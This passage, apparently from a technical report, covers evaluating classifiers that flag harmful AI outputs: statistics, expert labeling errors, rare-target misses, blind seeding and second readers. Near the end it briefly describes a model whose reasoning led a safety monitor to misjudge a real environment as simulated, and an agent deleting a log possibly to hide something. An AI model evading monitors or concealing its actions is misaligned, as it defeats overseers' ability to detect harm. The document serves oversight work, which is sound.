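Searching for a favourable cut-off also makes equally good classifiers more likely to appear different. Nine independent tests of such classifiers at the 5% level would give at least one significant result 37% of the time. The rate for nine neighbouring cut-offs would be lower because they share most of their data, but it would still be above 5%. The evaluator should write down the review budget before scoring the test, and correct for the number of comparisons if there are several budgets.

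For cases where the cut-off cannot be fixed in advance, Ash and Hughes-Oliver provide confidence bands. These are wide enough to contain the whole curve of differences with 95% confidence, so the reader can examine any point on it. On the PPARγ data, the bands show that ICM is worse than both other methods between roughly 2% and 50% of the list.

### How many harmful examples are needed

The required number depends on the difference in recall that the team wants to detect, δ, and on the share of harmful outputs that only one classifier catches, ψ. A standard formula for McNemar's test, which appears for example in a dental study protocol, *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, is

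H = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ².

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% level. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, ψ lies between δ, when the better classifier catches everything the other does, and the value for two classifiers that catch outputs independently. For a classifier with a recall of 60%, this gives:

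| Recall of the other classifier | Harmful examples, greatest overlap | Harmful examples, independent catches |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 45 |
| 40% | 37 | 100 |
| 50% | 77 | 391 |
| 55% | 155 | 1,537 |

For recalls near the middle of the range, dividing 4 by the square of the difference gives roughly the number of harmful examples needed, and closely reproduces the last column. A difference of ten points needs 4 / 0.1² = 400 harmful examples. If these have to come from a random sample of traffic, the team divides that number by the prevalence to get the number of outputs to label. Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024) explain this step for medical tests in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*. At a prevalence of 0.1%, getting 400 harmful examples would mean labelling about 400,000 outputs. Weighted sampling or synthetic cases can reduce that number.

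The overlap is hard to guess in advance. McCray, Titman and colleagues (2017), in *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe a study of whether an extra scan would raise the detection of pancreatic cancer from 81% to 90%. The study needed between 186 and 598 patients, depending on the overlap. They recommend estimating the overlap partway through and recalculating the sample size. But an early estimate is uncertain, and putting it straight into the formula can give absurd results, such as a sample size of −22 patients for an observed overlap of 86%. They therefore fit the overlap to all the results so far, allowing only values consistent with the expected detection rates.

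A triage team could do the same after labelling its first batch, provided it doesn't stop early just because one classifier is ahead. If the team can find only ten harmful outputs, it can reliably detect only a difference in recall of 60 to 70 percentage points.

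## How far can the expert's verdict be trusted?

Every measure so far depends on the expert's verdict being correct. Suppose experts recognize every harmful output but also call 1% of harmless outputs harmful. If they label a random sample from the running example's pool, prevalence will appear to be about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. On A's review list, the same error adds only about four false hits to the 60 real ones, so the hit rate rises from 12% to 12.9%. A's lift then appears to be 12.9% / 1.1% ≈ 12 instead of 120.

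B's lift falls from 60 to about 6, so A still looks about twice as good. Estimated recall falls as much as lift. If experts label 2,500 of the outputs that A did not select, they will call about 26 harmful, but only one of those will actually be harmful. Each labeled output represents 39.8 that A did not select, so A will seem to have missed more than 1,000 harmful outputs, and its estimated recall will be 6% instead of 60%.

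Misses distort lift less. If experts overlook 30% of harmful outputs wherever they appear, A's hit rate falls to 8.4% and the measured prevalence to 0.07%, so lift is still 120. But the experts then miss 18 of the 60 harmful outputs on the list.

### Correcting for known error rates

Let s be the share of harmful outputs that experts recognize, w the share of harmless outputs they wrongly call harmful, and π the true prevalence. The measured prevalence is

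m = sπ + w(1 − π).

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π = (m − w) / (s − w).

With m = 1.099%, s = 1 and w = 1%, it returns the true prevalence of 0.1%. But most of m is error, so a slightly wrong value of w changes the answer a great deal:

| Assumed w | Corrected prevalence | A's corrected hit rate | A's corrected lift |
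|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90% | 0.20% | 12.1% | 60 |
| 0.95% | 0.15% | 12.0% | 80 |
| 1.00% | 0.10% | 12.0% | 120 |
| 1.05% | 0.05% | 12.0% | 241 |
| 1.10% | −0.001% | 11.9% | none |

The lift in the fourth row is above the ceiling of 200, and the prevalence in the last row is negative. To estimate w to within 0.05 percentage points, a team would need about 152,000 harmless outputs whose labels it already trusts, more than the whole pool contains.

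The correction is more useful when the measured rate is well above the error rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a language model that judges whether two reviews of a scientific paper make the same criticism. The model recognizes 87.1% of matching pairs and wrongly matches 3.2% of the others. With these figures, the formula leaves a measured rate of 20% almost unchanged but lowers one of 5% to about 2%.

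At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected prevalence, but they apply the correction once the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. If 0.1% of outputs are harmful, the labeller reaches that threshold by wrongly flagging about one in 9,000 harmless outputs.

A single value of w may not fit both the random sample and the review list. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), where people judged whether emails were genuine, each additional phishing-like signal in a genuine email lowered their odds of judging it correctly by about 32%. A triage classifier selects harmless outputs that look harmful, so experts probably make more false positives on its list than in a random sample. If they wrongly confirm 10% of the harmless outputs on each list, A's hit rate becomes 20.8% and B's 15.4%,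 so A no longer looks twice as good as B. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate error rates on a sample drawn the same way as the one they want to correct. A triage team needs separate estimates for the review list and the random sample.

### Outputs with more than one defensible label

Experts sometimes disagree because the evidence is incomplete, even when neither has made a mistake. The label "intentionally misaligned" depends on what an agent knew and wanted, which its transcript may not reveal. Suppose an agent deletes a log file at the end of a task. If it wrote beforehand that it wanted to hide something, most reviewers would agree on the label. If it wrote nothing of the kind, the deletion could equally be tidying up. Even on the constructed cases in *PreAct-Bench*, agreement between annotators averaged only 0.464, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

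Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish three reasons why ratings vary. Raters interpret the task differently, their attention lapses, or they find both "yes" and "no" reasonable but must pick one. In the third case, two raters who see an output the same way can give opposite answers because one labels doubtful cases harmful and the other labels them harmless.

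This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong model. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate comments for toxicity. The model that the usual validation methods selected performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable answers. The researchers suggest letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option.

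Borderline outputs can also decide which triage classifier looks better. Suppose the example pool contains another 300 outputs that experts could reasonably label either way, and that A places 100 of them in its top 500 and B places 150:

| What counts as harmful | Prevalence | A's hit rate | A's lift | B's hit rate | B's lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases only | 0.1% | 12% | 120 | 6% | 60 |
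| Clear and borderline cases | 0.4% | 32% | 80 | 36% | 90 |

Reporting both rows shows the operator that the choice between A and B depends on what the policy is meant to cover, which a majority vote on each output would hide. To produce both rows from one set of reviews, experts have to grade severity instead of answering yes or no. Grading takes longer, and experts will disagree about the grades too unless they have worked examples of each one.

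### Why experts miss rare harm

People are more likely to miss what they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, 2005) asked observers to look for tools among overlapping pictures of objects. When half of the displays contained a tool, observers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, and they were also quicker to decide that no tool was there. Observers who can correct their last answer catch some of these misses, so some of them were hasty responses.

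The effect has appeared in many later experiments with images. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes one in which volunteers searched X-rays of luggage for the same 20 weapons, mixed into either 40 bags or 1,000. They missed about 20% of the weapons among 40 bags and 40% among 1,000. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that professional training does not remove the effect.

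How far an expert's verdict can be trusted also depends on how often each kind of target appears. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Experts who mostly see hacking might therefore overlook the occasional weapons case.

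The best evidence from ordinary professional work is a hospital study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). It added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the additions. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight.

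The laboratory differed from the clinic in prevalence, and in the laboratory the radiologists also knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made them less careful than in the clinic.

The effect would make a triage classifier look better than it is. About 12% of the outputs on A's list are harmful, compared with only 0.04% of those below the cut-off. Suppose experts read the whole pool and missed 12% of the harmful outputs on the list and 30% of those elsewhere. They would find 53 of A's 60 hits but only 28 of the 40 harmful outputs that A missed. A's recall would appear to be 65% instead of 60%, and its lift about 131 instead of 120.

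There is much less evidence about text. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of phishing, used equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails because realistic proportions would have required participants to judge far more emails. But the reason people miss rare targets in image searches may well apply to text too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people on image searches and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, which is also a risk for someone reading a long transcript.

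### What the flag tells the reviewer

Knowing that a classifier flagged an output may sway an expert's verdict. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this on 167 professional security analysts, each of whom judged 25 reported emails. One group saw the verdicts and explanations of an AI agent made by Microsoft, where Bono works, and a control group did not. The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts to see how analysts would respond.

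| Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, with AI | Analysts wrong, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, reversed from "not malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 14% | 35% |
| Not malicious, reversed from "malicious" | 46% | 17% |

A false alarm from the agent had little measurable effect on the analysts, but a false all-clear nearly tripled their misses. The first result is uncertain because each analyst saw only one false alarm, and a simple 95% interval for the six-point difference runs from about −13 to 25 points. The second result suggests a problem with using experts to check what a classifier missed. If they know that an output fell below the cut-off, they may approve it too readily, which would make the classifier's recall look too high.

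The control group's results also suggest that a false-positive rate of 1% is optimistic for difficult text. Analysts who saw no AI verdict called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious. The payment scheme encouraged this by giving four points for identifying a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one.

Hiding the scores and shuffling randomly chosen outputs into the review list would remove the cue. But experts would also lose the explanation of each flag, and may read more slowly without it.

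### Blind seeding

An operator can measure reviewers' errors by adding outputs with known labels to the queue without saying which they are, as Evans and colleagues did. They suggest that hospitals could use the method routinely to audit their readers.

Suppose a triage team uses 25 of its 500 reviews on known harmful outputs and 25 on random ones. The remaining 450 reviews of A's selections then yield 54 harmful outputs instead of 60. If the experts recognize 20 of the 25 planted cases, their estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 59% to 93%. Ten such rounds would narrow the interval to about five points either way. The random outputs can reveal only a high false positive rate, because the true rate could still be about 11% even if the experts wrongly flagged none of the 25.

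The planted cases must not count towards the hit rate, and the operator has to intercept the verdicts on them before anyone suspends an account. They also have to look real. Airports insert artificial threat images into baggage scans, but CREST, a British security research centre, warns that these may not be realistic enough to change screeners' estimates of how common threats are.

Seeding can also keep reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, including slowing responses and having two people search together. The only one that worked interrupted the search with bursts of frequent targets and gave observers feedback on whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms.

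*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tradeoff on a commercial platform where 290 people classified images of blood cells. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images and either 20% or 50% of the images on which people received feedback. The higher share reduced misses but raised false alarms.

They also compared yes-or-no answers with probabilities. When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other groups gave probabilities, which the researchers recalibrated against the images with known answers, first for each person and then for the group average. Those groups missed about 9% and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

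On A's review list, a 3% false-alarm rate would add about 13 false hits to the 60 real ones. In a random sample, the same rate would raise the measured prevalence from 0.1% to about 3%. A team could use these methods to avoid misses on the review list, but would need to check the positives again before using them to estimate prevalence.

### Second readers

Reading an output twice can reduce false positives or misses, depending on how the team combines the verdicts. Suppose each expert recognizes 70% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that experts' errors are independent. The table applies four rules to a random sample of 2,500 outputs and to A's review list:

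| Rule for calling an output harmful | Harmful outputs recognized | False-positive rate | Measured prevalence | A's apparent lift | Readings for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert says so | 70% | 1% | 1.07% | 9 | 2,500 |
| Two experts both say so | 49% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 100 | about 2,527 |
| Either of two says so | 91% | 2% | 2.08% | 6 | about 4,973 |
| Two read, a third settles disagreements | 78% | 0.03% | 0.11% | 87 | about 5,051 |

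The second rule is by far the cheapest way to correct the lift, because the second expert reads only the outputs that the first called harmful. At $50 a reading, it adds about $1,350 to the sample's cost. But it misses half of the harmful outputs, so it would be a poor rule for deciding which cases to act on. Adjudication misses fewer and costs about twice as much as a single reading.

Adding experts helps less when their errors aren't independent. Experts who trained together and see the same mix of outputs tend to make the same mistakes, and borderline outputs will mislead the second reader as well as the first. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues analysed, students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed them. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win when each voter is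 wrong more often than right.

### Language models as second readers

Language models are cheap enough to read a whole random sample, and boredom doesn't affect them. They might also notice different things from people, and double reading needs readers with different weaknesses. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system missed eight of 95 cancers, and 15 were missed by at least one human first reader. Seven of the AI's eight misses were masses, compared with seven of the 15 that people missed. These counts don't show whether the AI or the people read more accurately, because several people read each scan. The system also read images, not text.

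The main objection is that a language model may share the weaknesses of the classifier it is checking. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of a paper in about 20% of pairs, compared with 5% to 8% for two people or a person and an AI. Shared criticisms can be correct, so this is only indirect evidence of shared errors. The incident that Anthropic's monitor missed is a more direct warning. A model's reasoning led the monitor to treat a real environment as simulated, and a second model that read the same reasoning could have drawn the same conclusion.

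A classifier looks better than it is when the labeler misses the same harmful outputs. Suppose a language model labels every output that A did not select for review, but recognizes only ten of the 40 harmful ones. A's recall would appear to be 60 / 70, or 86%, and collecting more labels from the same model would not bring the estimate closer to the true recall of 60%.

Models can also neglect rare errors, though perhaps for different reasons than people do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check AI-written drafts against company accounts. The prompt stated how often drafts contained errors, and counted each check as three minutes of work and each undetected error as ten hours. Under those terms, checking everything was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. Almost every review checked either everything or nothing, and the model switched from one to the other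 near that rate. In all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. An operator who tells a model that only 0.1% of outputs are harmful may therefore get very little checking.

Blind seeding also works for models. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted four errors in each copy of real scientific papers, and AI reviewers caught between 45% and 50% of them. When a model is the second reader in triage, the most informative cases to plant are harmful outputs that the classifier ranked low and people found by other means. If the second model misses most of those too, it adds little as a check. A model from a different developer is less likely to share the classifier's training. Dobi and colleagues similarly keep their labelling model separate from the models that enforce Pinterest's rules. People still need to read some of the outputs that both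 the classifier and the second model rate as harmless, since errors the two share will not appear as disagreements.
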